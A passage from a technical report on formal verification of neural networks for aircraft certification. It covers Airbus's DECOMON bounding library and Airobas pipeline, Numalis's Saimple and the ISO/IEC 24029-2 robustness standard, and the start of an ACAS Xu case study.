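DECOMON computes a lower and an upper bound on each output of a network for a given set of inputs. The user then compares those bounds with the requirement, whereas PyRAT takes the property as an input and returns a verdict. Airbus publishes DECOMON's source code under the MIT licence, so anyone can read, change and reuse it. A reviewer can therefore check how DECOMON computes a bound, which is not possible with PyRAT because its code is closed.

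*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) credits DECOMON to Mélanie Ducoffe and dates it to 2021. Ducoffe joined Airbus's research and technology centre in 2019 and has also worked part-time on DEEL, a research project in Toulouse on machine learning for critical systems. Another developer, nhuet on GitHub, made most of the changes listed in the release notes.

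### Releases and recent development

DECOMON works on networks written in Keras, a Python library for building and training neural networks. Keras describes the layers and passes the arithmetic to another library, its backend. According to Airbus' *Releases*, the project's change log, version 0.2.0 moved DECOMON from Keras 2 to Keras 3. This allows PyTorch as a backend as well as TensorFlow (Airbus' *Decomon*, the front page of the documentation).

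Airbus made all four packaged releases between July 2023 and January 2024. The *Decomon* page on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages, still lists version 0.2.1, from 26 January 2024, as the latest. The page's description of DECOMON as relying on TensorFlow and not on PyTorch no longer matches the code.

Work on DECOMON has continued, but the newest code is not in any package. In *Introducing DECOMON* (April 2025), Ducoffe told users to install a separate branch of the code, "refactor", which needs two further libraries. Ducoffe also keeps a personal copy of the repository, labelled "ongoing development for decomon", which has no releases. The community around the library is small. Ecosyste.ms' *Decomon*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, lists 12 proposed changes in a year, two of them merged, and 12 downloads of the package in a month. The last change was about ten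 months old when Ecosyste.ms listed the repository. An applicant who wanted to use DECOMON would first have to choose and freeze a version.

### Linear relaxation

DECOMON encloses a network between two linear functions of its inputs. For every input x in the chosen set,

w·x + b ≤ f(x) ≤ w′·x + b′

where w·x means that each input is multiplied by its own coefficient and the results are added up. The network f may be very complicated between these two functions, but the functions themselves are easy to deal with. For example, the largest value of a linear function over a box is always at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients show which one.

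As with zonotopes, linear layers need no approximation, and the loss of precision comes from the activation functions. For an unstable ReLU, whose input z has a range [l, u] that includes both signs, the upper line is the one that PyRAT uses:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

There is more freedom below. Any line az with a between 0 and 1 stays under the ReLU's graph. PyRAT's zonotopes always use the line parallel to the upper one. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, instead choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and the graph. That area is

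(1 − a)u²/2 + al²/2

which changes linearly with a, so the minimum is at one end of the range. Their method, CROWN, sets a = 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise. With this choice, CROWN could guarantee robustness to disturbances up to 26% larger than an earlier method with parallel lines could.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the choice of slope affects only precision. An optimiser can therefore search for better slopes without risking a false proof, just as PyRAT can search for multipliers in its dual bound. The "α" in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP, refers to this kind of search.

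Linear relaxation also works for curved activations such as sigmoid and tanh. Where the curve bends only one way, a chord between its end points bounds it on one side and a tangent bounds it on the other. This is useful for aircraft software. Ducoffe (2022) notes in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* that networks implemented in SCADE, a development tool for embedded control software, often use softsign, an S-shaped function, and that few complete verifiers can handle such functions.

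### Forward and backward propagation

Once every layer has its bounds, they have to be combined into bounds for the whole network. DECOMON can do this in two directions. The forward methods start at the inputs and move through the layers in order, and there are three of them:

- Interval bound propagation carries constant bounds, which makes it the same as PyRAT's box domain.
- The affine method carries a pair of linear functions of the network's inputs for each neuron.
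- The hybrid method carries both and uses the tighter one, much as PyRAT runs boxes alongside zonotopes.

The absolute-value network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1], shows what the lines add to constant bounds, which gave [0, 2]. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line of each ReLU is 0.5z + 0.5, where z is x for the first and −x for the second:

ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

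y ≤ 1

The x terms cancel. They also cancel in the lower lines, x and −x, which add up to 0. The result is [0, 1], the exact range, which zonotopes also gave.

The backward method, CROWN, starts at the output and writes it in terms of the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron in that layer with the neuron's upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient in the current expression, and then collects the terms. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain.

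Going backward is more precise because terms can cancel before any approximation takes place. Suppose the network above goes on to compute

s = y + ReLU(1 − y)

Since y never exceeds 1, the new ReLU changes nothing and s is always exactly 1. The methods give these bounds:

| Method | Bounds on s |
|---|---|
| Forward, constant bounds | [0, 3] |
| Forward, affine or hybrid bounds | [0, 2] |
| Backward, with constant bounds for the hidden layers | [1, 1.5] |
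| Backward, with affine bounds for the hidden layers | [1, 1] |

The affine method has already reduced y to the range [0, 1] when it reaches the new ReLU, and it computes the same range for ReLU(1 − y). Adding the two ranges gives [0, 2] for s, because the method has not kept the information that one term falls as the other rises. The backward method starts from s. If it has a lower bound of at least 0 for 1 − y, it replaces ReLU(1 − y) with 1 − y, the y terms cancel, and s is exactly 1.

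The lines that bound a ReLU depend on the range [l, u] of its input. A forward method computes these ranges as it goes, but a backward pass starts at the last hidden layer, before it has any information about the layers that feed it. The ranges must therefore come from a separate method, which Ducoffe calls an oracle. In the third row of the table, the oracle uses constant bounds, which put y in [0, 2] and 1 − y in [−1, 1]. The new ReLU then seems to need an enclosure with the upper line 0.5(1 − y) + 0.5, which allows s to be as large as 1 + 0.5y. The backward pass correctly bounds y by 1, so it gives 1.5 as the upper bound on s. This bound is valid, and it is loose only because of the oracle's constant bounds.

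DECOMON can use any of the three forward methods as the oracle. It can also use full CROWN, which treats each hidden layer as if it were the output and runs a separate backward pass for it. This is usually the most precise option and takes the most computation. For m layers of n neurons, one backward pass takes time proportional to mn³, and full CROWN takes time proportional to m²n³. This is still modest compared with the computation exact solvers need. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

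The choice of method also depends on how many inputs and outputs the network has. The affine method stores a coefficient for each of the network's inputs at every neuron, which takes a lot of memory when the input is an image with 150,528 numbers. The backward method stores a coefficient for each output instead. Ducoffe (2024) notes in *Robustness Verification* that this makes it suitable for a classifier with ten classes, but not for a network that generates images.

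*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) proves that the backward method is sound for any network whose operations form a graph without loops. An applicant could cite this theorem when justifying the method under DO-333, although the theorem assumes exact real arithmetic and DECOMON's calculations are rounded.

### Bounds as a Keras model

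DECOMON builds a second Keras model to compute bounds, whereas most verifiers read a network from a file and analyse it in their own program. Its *clone* function replaces each layer of the original network with one that computes bounds, so a Dense layer (a multiplication by a matrix of weights) becomes a DecomonDense layer. The user then passes the lowest and highest value of each input to two other functions, which return certified lower and upper bounds on the network's outputs. CROWN is the default method. In the packaged version, the network can have only one input, which must be a flat list of numbers, so an image has to be flattened first.

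This design makes DECOMON easy to learn for someone who already uses Keras. It also removes a source of error, because DECOMON can analyze a network trained in Keras without first converting it to an exchange format and parsing it.

The main advantage, however, is that the bounds are differentiable. Keras can compute how a bound would change if each weight changed slightly, as it does for an ordinary training error. A team can therefore include the bounds in the training objective, which is known as certified training. For each training example, DECOMON computes bounds over a small box around the input. The loss combines the usual prediction error, a penalty if the upper bound exceeds the highest output the requirement allows, and another penalty if the lower bound falls below the lowest.

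Certified training can have a large effect. Xu and colleagues trained a recurrent network to judge whether a text was positive or negative, then tried to prove that replacing one word with a synonym would not change its answer. After ordinary training, the network was right on 84.9% of the test texts, but none of their methods could prove the property for more than 0.6%. After training with bounds from a backward pass, its accuracy was 81.3% and they could prove the property for 79.0%. Images are harder. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their best certified network misclassified 53.7% of the undisturbed images, which no aircraft maker could accept. Airbus has tried certified training on a network that predicts structural stress, where it reduced the rate of successful attacks on the five most troublesome outputs by 5 to 10%.

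The design is less attractive to an auditor because a proof from DECOMON depends on the DECOMON layers, Keras 3 and the backend. Keras and its backends are large libraries that were not written for certification. The "refactor" branch adds JacobiNet, which computes derivatives, and KerasCustom, which supplies operations that Keras lacks. A network built outside Keras also needs Onnx2Keras3, which converts it from the ONNX format. The original network and its bounds both run on Keras, so comparing them might not reveal a Keras fault that affects both in the same way.

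The bounding code may contain errors. The notes for version 0.1.0 list fixes to the bounds for softplus, an activation function, and to the backward pass through batch normalisation, a common type of layer. It is unclear from the notes whether the faults could have produced wrong bounds. For the same release, the developers added automatic checks of data types and also ran the test suite on Windows and macOS, so they were clearly looking for such problems.

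Certified training makes a bug of this kind more dangerous. If DECOMON computed bounds that were too narrow for certain weights, training would tend to push the network towards those weights, because they reduce the loss. The network would then pass the final verification with DECOMON because of the same bug. A team that trains with DECOMON's bounds would be safer verifying the network with a tool that shares no code with DECOMON, such as PyRAT.

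In the 2022 slides, Ducoffe lists bugs in existing solvers and network formats among the obstacles to industrial use. She adds that verification tools mainly serve data scientists, who work with high-level code, and that there is no assurance that a property still holds once the network is embedded in an aircraft computer. DECOMON does not give this assurance either, because it analyses the Keras model and not the inference model.

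### Input sets

Once DECOMON has a linear bound w·x + b, it needs the smallest or largest value of that bound over the permitted inputs. This is simple for the three kinds of set that the library supports:

| Set of inputs | Typical use | Smallest value of w·x + b |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Each sensor has its own tolerance | Take the low end for inputs with positive coefficients and the high end for the others |
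| Ball of radius ε around x₀ | A limit on the disturbance as a whole | w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖ |
| Polytope given by its vertices | Inputs that depend on each other | Compute it at every vertex and take the smallest |

For balls, the user can limit the largest change to any input (the L∞ norm), the sum of all changes (L1) or the straight-line distance (L2). The size ‖w‖ of the coefficients is then the L1 norm for an L∞ ball, the L∞ norm for an L1 ball and the L2 norm for an L2 ball.

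Polytopes are useful because physical quantities rarely vary independently. An aircraft's weight and approach speed tend to rise together, for instance, so a box would include combinations that never occur. But the number of vertices can grow very quickly with the number of inputs (a box with 20 inputs has more than a million), so Ducoffe recommends polytopes only for networks with few inputs.

Ducoffe's 2025 slides also list random disturbances, such as Gaussian noise within a ball. They cite earlier research in which accepting 99.99% confidence instead of certainty made the guaranteed size of disturbance about 1.8 to 3.5 times as large. The result is no longer a proof about every input, and an applicant would have to justify the assumed noise distribution.

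### Properties

The simplest use of DECOMON is to find the worst-case variation of an output. For example, if a network reads sensors with known tolerances, DECOMON can bound how far the sensor noise could move its prediction. For a classifier, the user bounds the differences between scores instead, as PyRAT does.

Airbus also has a more unusual requirement for surrogate models, which are small networks that imitate slow simulations. Airbus has physical models of braking distance that authorities accept, but they need too much memory and computing time to run on board. A network could replace them in flight. Overestimating the distance is a nuisance, but underestimating it could send an aircraft off the end of the runway, so the network must never predict a shorter distance than the physical models do.

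DECOMON can bound the network but knows nothing about the reference model, which may be a black box. The approach in Ducoffe's 2022 slides relies on physics to fill the gap:

1. Engineers divide the range of inputs into cells and run the reference model at the corners.
2. Braking distance increases with speed, so the reference model cannot exceed its value at the worst corner anywhere in the cell.
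3. DECOMON computes a lower bound for the network over the whole cell.
4. If this lower bound is at least as large as the value at the worst corner, the network over-estimates everywhere in the cell.

If the bound is too loose, the engineers split the cell and run DECOMON on the pieces. They don't need to run the reference model again, since its value at the worst corner still holds for every piece. The proof depends on the assumption about the reference model in the second step, and that assumption has to be justified separately.

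Ducoffe, Sébastien Gerchinovitz and Jayant Sen Gupta had earlier tried a statistical approach to the same problem. They raised all of the network's predictions by a fixed amount, large enough to remove the under-estimates from a calibration set of 181,000 samples. They could then guarantee that at most one prediction in 2,500 would be an under-estimate, with a one-in-a-billion risk that the guarantee was wrong because of an unlucky sample. The method needs no assumption about either model, but it made the mean squared error at least 16 times larger, and an error rate of one in 2,500 is a weak guarantee for a safety function. It also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples, whereas authorities want the whole operational domain covered. A proof with DECOMON applies equally to rare and common inputs.

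Partial monotonicity is a requirement on the network alone. If the aircraft is faster, the predicted braking distance should not get shorter, even if both predictions are safely above the reference. For a continuous input such as speed, this holds if the network's derivative with respect to that input is never negative. JacobiNet expresses derivatives as Keras layers, which should allow DECOMON to bound them like any other output. For inputs that can take only a few separate values, where derivatives don't exist, Guillaume Vidot and colleagues used an exact solver in 2022. It took less than ten hours on a laptop for the braking-distance network.

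The last property on Ducoffe's list concerns networks that locate a single object in an image, such as a runway. Their accuracy is usually measured by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles divided by the total area they cover together. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) developed a way to turn bounds on the corners of the predicted rectangle into bounds on this ratio. The method works with any verifier that can supply the corner bounds, and Airbus has applied it to runway detection.

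### From bounds to verdicts: Airobas

On its own, DECOMON is sound in real arithmetic but incomplete, because it can prove a property but never refute one. Splitting the input ranges helps only when the network has few inputs.

Incomplete methods can still prove most cases safe. Ducoffe's 2022 slides compare them with complete methods on three ACAS Xu networks, for 304,000 boxes of inputs. The incomplete methods proved between 70% and 84% of the boxes safe in 7 to 15 minutes, while the complete ones needed between 4 hours 20 minutes and 198 hours. Running the fast method first, then the slow one on the remaining boxes, is therefore sensible.

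Airbus built a second open-source library, Airobas, to do this. Airbus' *AIROBAS*, its introductory page, sorts verification methods by the answers they can give:

- "No/maybe" methods are adversarial attacks, which can find a counterexample but cannot show that there is none. Airobas takes them from CleverHans, an existing library of attacks.
- "Yes/maybe" methods compute bounds, and Airobas uses DECOMON for this.
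- "Yes/no" methods are exact solvers, which can settle any case given enough time.

The user supplies a trained network, a property and a list of test points. Each stage settles the points it can and passes the rest to the next one. Attacks usually run first, then DECOMON, then the exact solver, but users can reorder stages, leave them out or add their own methods. On the networks that predict structural stress, the full chain was 3 to 16 times faster than the exact solver alone.

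Ducoffe and colleagues wrote the exact stage themselves, on top of the commercial solver Gurobi. It turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One standard way to write a ReLU with input h, output z and input range [l, u] uses a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ h − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force z to be 0, and the second allows this only if h is not positive. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal h. The four constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. The program then negates the property by requiring at least one output to break its limit. Any solution Gurobi finds is a counterexample, and if Gurobi proves that none exists, the property holds.

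The constraints contain l and u, so even the exact stage relies on bounds from an incomplete method. Tighter bounds rule out more cases in advance and save time, but incorrect bounds could exclude a real counterexample. In the 2024 version, this stage computed its own bounds by propagating intervals symbolically, and the team planned to use CROWN's instead. This would probably make the solver faster, but a bug in DECOMON could then affect both stages that produce proofs.

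A "proved" verdict from Airobas can come from either DECOMON or the exact solver, so an applicant would have to justify both, along with the closed-source Gurobi. The applicant would not have to justify the attack stage in the same way, because its counterexamples are easy to check. Airobas's verdicts also apply only to the neighbourhoods of the test points, so the applicant needs another argument for the inputs in between.

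## Saimple: Numalis's commercial verifier and the ISO robustness standard

DECOMON's code is public, and CEA-List has published PyRAT's method but not its code. Saimple is a closed product, and its maker, Numalis, discloses little about how Saimple computes its results. But Numalis leads the work on the international standard for robustness proofs, and so has helped define what such a proof should contain.

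Arnault Ioualalen founded Numalis in 2015 with Matthieu Martel, his former doctoral supervisor. Their first aim was to make critical avionics code more accurate, according to Numalis' company history, *Ensuring technology serves society’s best interests*. The Montpellier company later moved into neural networks with support from the DGA, the French defence procurement agency. According to Numalis' *Projects Consortium*, its first tools for networks came from CALVINN, a DGA project from 2018 to 2020 that brought in experts from Thales, Safran, Renault and other manufacturers. Numalis has 23 staff, according to a recent company slide deck.

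### How an analysis works

Saimple reads networks in the ONNX format. The final report of the MLEAP project, which Numalis co-wrote and EASA published, lists convolutional, residual and recurrent networks as supported and custom layers as the main gap. Support for object detectors was then still in beta. The recent slides include detectors without the beta label and describe language models as ongoing research.

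Saimple also analyses support vector machines (SVMs), an older kind of model that scores an input by comparing it with selected training examples:

f(x) = c₁K(x₁, x) + c₂K(x₂, x) + … + b

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and training picks the examples xᵢ and the coefficients. Saimple accepts linear, quadratic and cubic kernels, as well as the radial basis function, which falls off exponentially with the square of the distance between the inputs. Of the ten tools the MLEAP report describes, only Saimple and the academic program Saver can handle SVMs. There is some industrial demand for tools that can validate SVMs. The missile maker MBDA sponsored a project with Numalis in 2021 and 2022 on validating SVMs and neural networks.

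The slides illustrate the analysis with a picture of a runway. The user chooses the picture, a type of noise and an intensity Δ. Saimple encloses every noisy version of the picture in one shape and passes that shape through the network's layers, as PyRAT does. If the whole output shape lies in the region for the "runway" class, the network classifies every noisy version as a runway.

Numalis calls the result for a classifier "dominance". In the usual test, one class dominates if its lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. If "runway" scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and "taxiway" between 0.1 and 0.3, "runway" dominates. If the range for "taxiway" reached 0.75, the result would be inconclusive. Numalis's public material does not make clear whether Saimple can also bound the difference between two scores, as PyRAT does to settle some of these cases.

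Saimple can repeat the analysis over a validation dataset and draw a "robustness map", which colours stable data points blue and unstable ones yellow. One point on the slides has a maximum Δ of 0.00225, presumably the largest intensity at which Saimple could prove the decision stable. A low value may mean that the network is fragile near that point or that Saimple's enclosure was too loose to prove more, and the map alone doesn't show which.

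Users can also define their own noise with ordinary noise libraries, according to Numalis' *Neural network validation*. A noise library usually produces individual noisy images, but a proof requires a shape that contains all of them. If Saimple inferred the shape from samples, it could leave out a rare case, which would make the proof unsound. Numalis does not explain on the page how Saimple obtains the shape, so an applicant would have to ask.

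According to Numalis's *Saimple, Static Analyzer for AI Validation*, customers can use the tool online, through a web interface or an API (a way for other programs to call it), or install it on their own computers. Local installation has a clear advantage for certification work, because the applicant has to qualify one fixed version of the tool and keep using it.

### Why an undisclosed domain is a problem

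The MLEAP report says Saimple's analysis uses "several proprietary abstract domains" but does not define them, although the method's soundness depends on those definitions.

A soundness argument for abstract interpretation usually involves two functions. The abstraction α turns a set of values into a shape, and the concretisation γ turns a shape back into all the values it contains. For intervals, α turns the set {1, 2, 5} into [1, 5], and γ turns [1, 5] into every number from 1 to 5. The original set lies inside the result, as it must. Each layer f of the network also needs a matching operation f♯ on shapes, such that

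f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a))

for every shape a. In words, the new shape must contain every value the layer can produce from the old one. If this holds for every layer, it holds for the whole network.

The MLEAP report presents a Galois connection, a precisely matched pair of functions α and γ, as the condition for correctness, which is stricter than necessary. PyRAT's zonotopes don't form one in general, because a set may have no single smallest zonotope around it, but they are sound because each operation satisfies the containment above. An authority would therefore want to see a proof of containment for each type of layer, along with the definition of the shapes, since nobody outside Numalis can check the proof without it.

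Testing is a poor substitute for reading the verifier's formulas. Suppose a domain placed the upper line for a ReLU on [−1, 1] at 0.5x + 0.4 instead of 0.5x + 0.5. The line would exclude real outputs only where x is above 0.8 or below −0.8, and never by more than 0.1. In a deep network, the slack in other layers would usually hide the error, so thousands of test runs might not reveal it. A reviewer who could read the formula would find it quickly.

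Numalis could keep Saimple's code closed and still let others review its definitions. AbsInt sells Astrée as a closed product, but its developers described its abstract domains in scientific papers. Numalis could also show its definitions to an applicant or an authority in confidence, as suppliers of aircraft equipment often do with design data. That might satisfy the authority, but the wider research community could not check the definitions for mistakes.

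Numalis says it has published more than 40 scientific articles. Ioualalen and Martel's best-known joint papers are about numerical accuracy. One from 2012 introduced an abstract domain that represents many mathematically equivalent versions of a formula, so that a program can choose the version with the smallest rounding error. Another, from 2019, was about choosing the number of bits for each part of a neural network. Both papers show expertise in abstract interpretation and rounding, but neither specifies the shapes that Saimple passes through a network.

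### ISO/IEC 24029-2

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, is an overview. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods and applies to all industries.

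Under Part 2, the user first uses attributes with clear limits to define a domain, the set of inputs the network has to handle. The domain is similar to an operational design domain in aviation. The user then states a property mathematically, and a formal method returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The standard has four kinds of property.

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. For a classifier, the criterion is whether the decision is the same for every input in the domain. For example, a picture of a runway should still be classified as "runway" when each pixel may change by up to two levels of brightness. The question can be closed, as in this example, or open, such as what the largest domain is on which the decision is stable. A stability criterion must specify at least the domain, the set of outputs and the expected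 property. It also requires knowing in advance what the network should output.

Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the inputs change, and the user compares it with what is already known about the task. For instance, an aircraft that slows by 2 m/s every second needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. Between 69 and 71 m/s, this distance grows from 1,190 to 1,260 metres. If a verifier showed that a network's predictions for these speeds stay between 1,180 and 1,270 metres, the engineers would have little to worry about. Bounds of 900 and 1,600 metres would mean either that the network is far too sensitive or that the verifier is imprecise.

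Relevance ranks the inputs by their impact on the output. In y = 3a − b, the input a is more relevant than b, because the same change in a changes y three times as much. In a Numalis case study, a classifier for flying objects correctly recognised an airliner in front of mountains, but the relevance map highlighted the clouds and the outline of the mountains as well as the aircraft. The engineers then replaced the top and bottom of the picture with uniform colours, which removed the aircraft, and the network still classified the picture as an airliner. It had apparently learned to recognise the boundary between land and sky.

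Reachability has a narrower meaning in the standard than in most research on verifiers. It concerns whether an AI agent can reach certain states in its environment, so it involves the whole control loop and not just the network's outputs. Suppose a drone starts at a height of 100 to 110 metres, and a verifier shows that its network commands a vertical speed between −2 and +1 m/s at every height from 0 to 200 metres. After ten seconds, the drone must be between 80 and 120 metres, so it cannot have hit the ground. After a minute, the same calculation allows heights below zero, although the network might have levelled the drone out long before. A more precise analysis divides the heights into small cells, bounds the command in each one and tracks which cells the drone can enter next.

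The standard allows solvers, abstract interpretation, model checking and two forms of reachability analysis. Solvers turn the network into constraints, as the exact stage of Airobas does. Model checking tests whether a formal statement holds in every state of a model. One form of reachability analysis applies when the environment is deterministic, as in the drone example. The other estimates the probability of reaching a state when the environment involves chance.

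Part 2 also covers the network's life cycle, from design to operation. Its clause on deployment addresses changes of arithmetic and the reordering of calculations, both of which happen when engineers convert a trained model into an inference model. No clause is devoted to validating the verifier itself. A report that follows ISO/IEC 24029-2 should make clear what was proved and over which inputs, but an applicant would still need the aviation standards to show that the proof can be trusted.

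The 2023 edition is still current, and its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), shows no revision. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. Countries had finished voting on it by June 2026, but ISO still listed it as under development at that time. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) restates the four properties for testing. According to the draft, statistical approaches are not sound but can explore a wider range of inputs.

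### How Saimple's reports match the standard

Numalis's slides assign Saimple's measurements to the same four properties:

| Property | What Saimple computes | What the user has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether one class dominates under a given noise, and a robustness map | The data points, the noise and its intensity |
| Sensitivity | Bounds on how far the outputs vary | The variation to expect |
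| Relevance | A map of each input's influence | A judgement on whether the influence makes sense |
| Reachability | Bounds on the network's outputs at each step | The control loop and a model of the environment |

Reachability takes the most extra work. The MLEAP report says Saimple can analyse it only if someone builds the loop around the tool. For an aircraft, that loop would need a model of the flight dynamics that is itself a sound enclosure.

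Numalis makes two stronger claims. On its validation page, written before the standard came out, it promised that Saimple would be "the very first tool to natively implement the standard". In the slides, it claims that Saimple ensures compliance with the series. A tool cannot ensure this alone, because Part 2 also requires a suitable domain and a well-chosen property, which the user must supply. Engineers could also follow the standard without Saimple, by proving a stability criterion with PyRAT or DECOMON and documenting it in the same form. Saimple's practical advantage is that, according to Numalis' *Saimple* (2020), it generates audit reports automatically, which could save a team a lot of paperwork.

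### The abstract gradient

Saimple differs most from the other two verifiers in how it handles relevance. Most methods for explaining a network work on one input at a time. They compute a gradient, which describes how much the output would change if each input value changed slightly, and display it as a map over the image. According to the draft of Part 3, such explanations can vary widely from one input to the next, which makes them hard to generalise from.

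An abstract gradient encloses the gradient over a whole region. It gives a range for the influence of each input on each output, and the true influence stays within that range everywhere in the region. The principle can be shown with a small network:

y = 3·ReLU(a) + ReLU(b − 0.5)

Let a lie between 0.5 and 1, and b between 0 and 1. The first ReLU is always on, so the derivative of y with respect to a is 3. The second is off when b is below 0.5 and on when b is above it, so the derivative with respect to b is either 0 or 1. The abstract gradient is therefore [3, 3] for a and [0, 1] for b.

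An ordinary gradient at b = 0.2 would be 0, which suggests that b has no influence, but the abstract gradient shows that b can have some. It also proves that a is more relevant than b throughout the region, because the two ranges don't overlap. If they did, the order would be undecided. Such overlaps are likely to be common in images, where thousands of neighbouring pixels have similar influence.

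The ranges also limit the size of the effect. Moving b across its whole range, which has width 1, can change y by at most 1 × 1 = 1. The actual change is 0.5, so the bound is valid but loose.

This calculation uses ordinary interval arithmetic, which may not be Numalis's method. According to the MLEAP report, Numalis's version is unpublished and applies classical abstract domains to the gradient as well as the inputs. Numalis did this work with the European Space Agency (ESA) in 2021 and 2022.

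ESA's AITIVE-GNC project studied AI for spacecraft guidance, navigation and control. City, University of London led it, with Numalis, the French civil aviation university ENAC and the Portuguese company Spin.Works as subcontractors. Zenati (2023), in *Executive Summary Report*, describes two test cases, one using simulated images of craters and the other a simulated landing on Mars. Numalis used abstract gradients to explain the networks and "abstract boundaries" to verify them. City used SHAP, an established method that divides a single prediction into contributions from each input. The summary gives no figures for how tight Numalis's bounds were or how long they took to compute, so it is weak evidence that the method works on large networks.

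ESA's *Artificial Intelligence techniques for GNC design, implementation and verification* sets the project's target at technology readiness level 3, an experimental demonstration of the concept. It also requires the software to be available to anyone in ESA's member states under a community licence. It is unclear whether this requirement covers any of Numalis's own code. If it does, a reviewer in Europe may be able to learn more about the abstract gradient than Numalis has published.

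For certification, the most useful application may be proving monotonicity rather than producing explanations. In the small network above, both ranges are zero or higher, which proves that y never falls when a or b rises. Airbus wants this property, called partial monotonicity, from its braking-distance network. An authority can accept or reject such a statement on clear grounds, whereas someone must still judge whether a relevance map highlights the right pixels.

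The MLEAP report names Saimple as the only tool that can analyse relevance formally. This may no longer be true in practice, because DECOMON combined with JacobiNet, which Ducoffe released later, should give much the same information with open-source code.

### Tool vendor and standard editor

Numalis's 2020 brochure describes its chief executive as the leader of the 24029 series and the company as responsible for neural network robustness in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. Numalis therefore helps write the standards that its product is meant to satisfy.

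The arrangement is reasonable because few people know both abstract interpretation and neural networks well, and many of them work for organisations with a tool to promote. A standard written without these experts would probably set requirements that no verifier can meet. Part 2 also doesn't favour Numalis's technique, since it allows solvers and model checking alongside abstract interpretation. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which compete with formal ones for the same budgets.

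However, Numalis does have a conflict of interest, most clearly over relevance. Researchers usually treat relevance as a matter of explainability, and Numalis's slides also list it there, separately from robustness. Yet it is one of the four properties in the robustness standard, and according to a report that Numalis co-wrote, only Numalis sells a tool that can assess it formally. A customer who wants formal evidence for all four properties therefore has a reason to buy Saimple. There may still be a sound technical reason for including relevance, since a network that relies on the background of an image is unlikely to be robust. The slides also present the series as a route to compliance with the EU's AI Act, which would make the standard more valuable to anyone selling tools for it.

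ISO's process limits one company's influence over a standard. National standards bodies vote on each draft, and it passes the enquiry stage only if at least two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The vote on Part 2 ran from July to October 2022. The European committee on AI standards collaborated on the text. ISO also asks contributors to declare patents that users of the standard might need, and it had received no such declarations when it published Part 2.

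The review added formal definitions of relevance and reachability, which were missing from the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022). It also turned the advice that a domain needs clearly defined attributes into a requirement.

The review missed what looks like an editing mistake in the note on sensitivity. The draft note described a sensitive network as one that responds when a change in the input is informative. The published note describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its outputs in that situation, which contradicts the definition directly above it. The mistake doesn't benefit Numalis or anyone else, but because of it, applicants have reason to write out the exact mathematical property in a certification file instead of citing the standard's term.

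National delegations include employees of other companies with their own interests, so the votes balance those interests but don't remove them. The votes also cover only the document. ISO does not certify products, and its approval of Part 2 is not evidence that Saimple implements the standard correctly.

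## PyRAT in Airbus's collision-avoidance study

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, suits formal verification unusually well because its designers have recorded the right answer for a dense grid of situations in large tables. In 2021 a team led by Airbus used these tables to design a controller that runs a neural network only where a verifier has proved the network correct. A second Airbus-led team repeated the work with PyRAT in 2024, following the draft of ED-324.

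### The tables and the networks

About once a second, ACAS Xu takes in seven inputs that describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder:

- the distance ρ to the intruder
- the angle θ to the intruder, relative to the drone's own heading
- the intruder's heading ψ, also relative to the drone's own
- the speeds of the two aircraft
- the time τ until they lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

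It then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

The tables contain a cost for each advisory at every point of a grid over these inputs, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest cost. The designers computed the costs in advance from a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. There are five tables, one for each previous advisory, and each has nearly 90 million grid points, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). Each table takes up 944 MB, so all five need about 4.7 GB. The latest versions of one widely used flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

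Researchers at Stanford proposed replacing the tables with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants. At four bytes per weight or constant, the 45 networks take up 2.4 MB in total.

But the networks only approximate the tables. Boniol and colleagues compared five of them with the tables at the grid points. The networks agreed with the tables 92 to 99% of the time where the advisory is "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70% of the time where the advisory is a turn. Part of the mismatch may come from a difference in versions, since the networks date from an early prototype and the tables in this comparison have ten values of τ instead of nine. Average accuracy is misleading anyway, because most of the grid covers situations that require no action. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the advisories are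 "clear of conflict", compared with only 15% within 5,000 feet.

### Ten properties or the whole table

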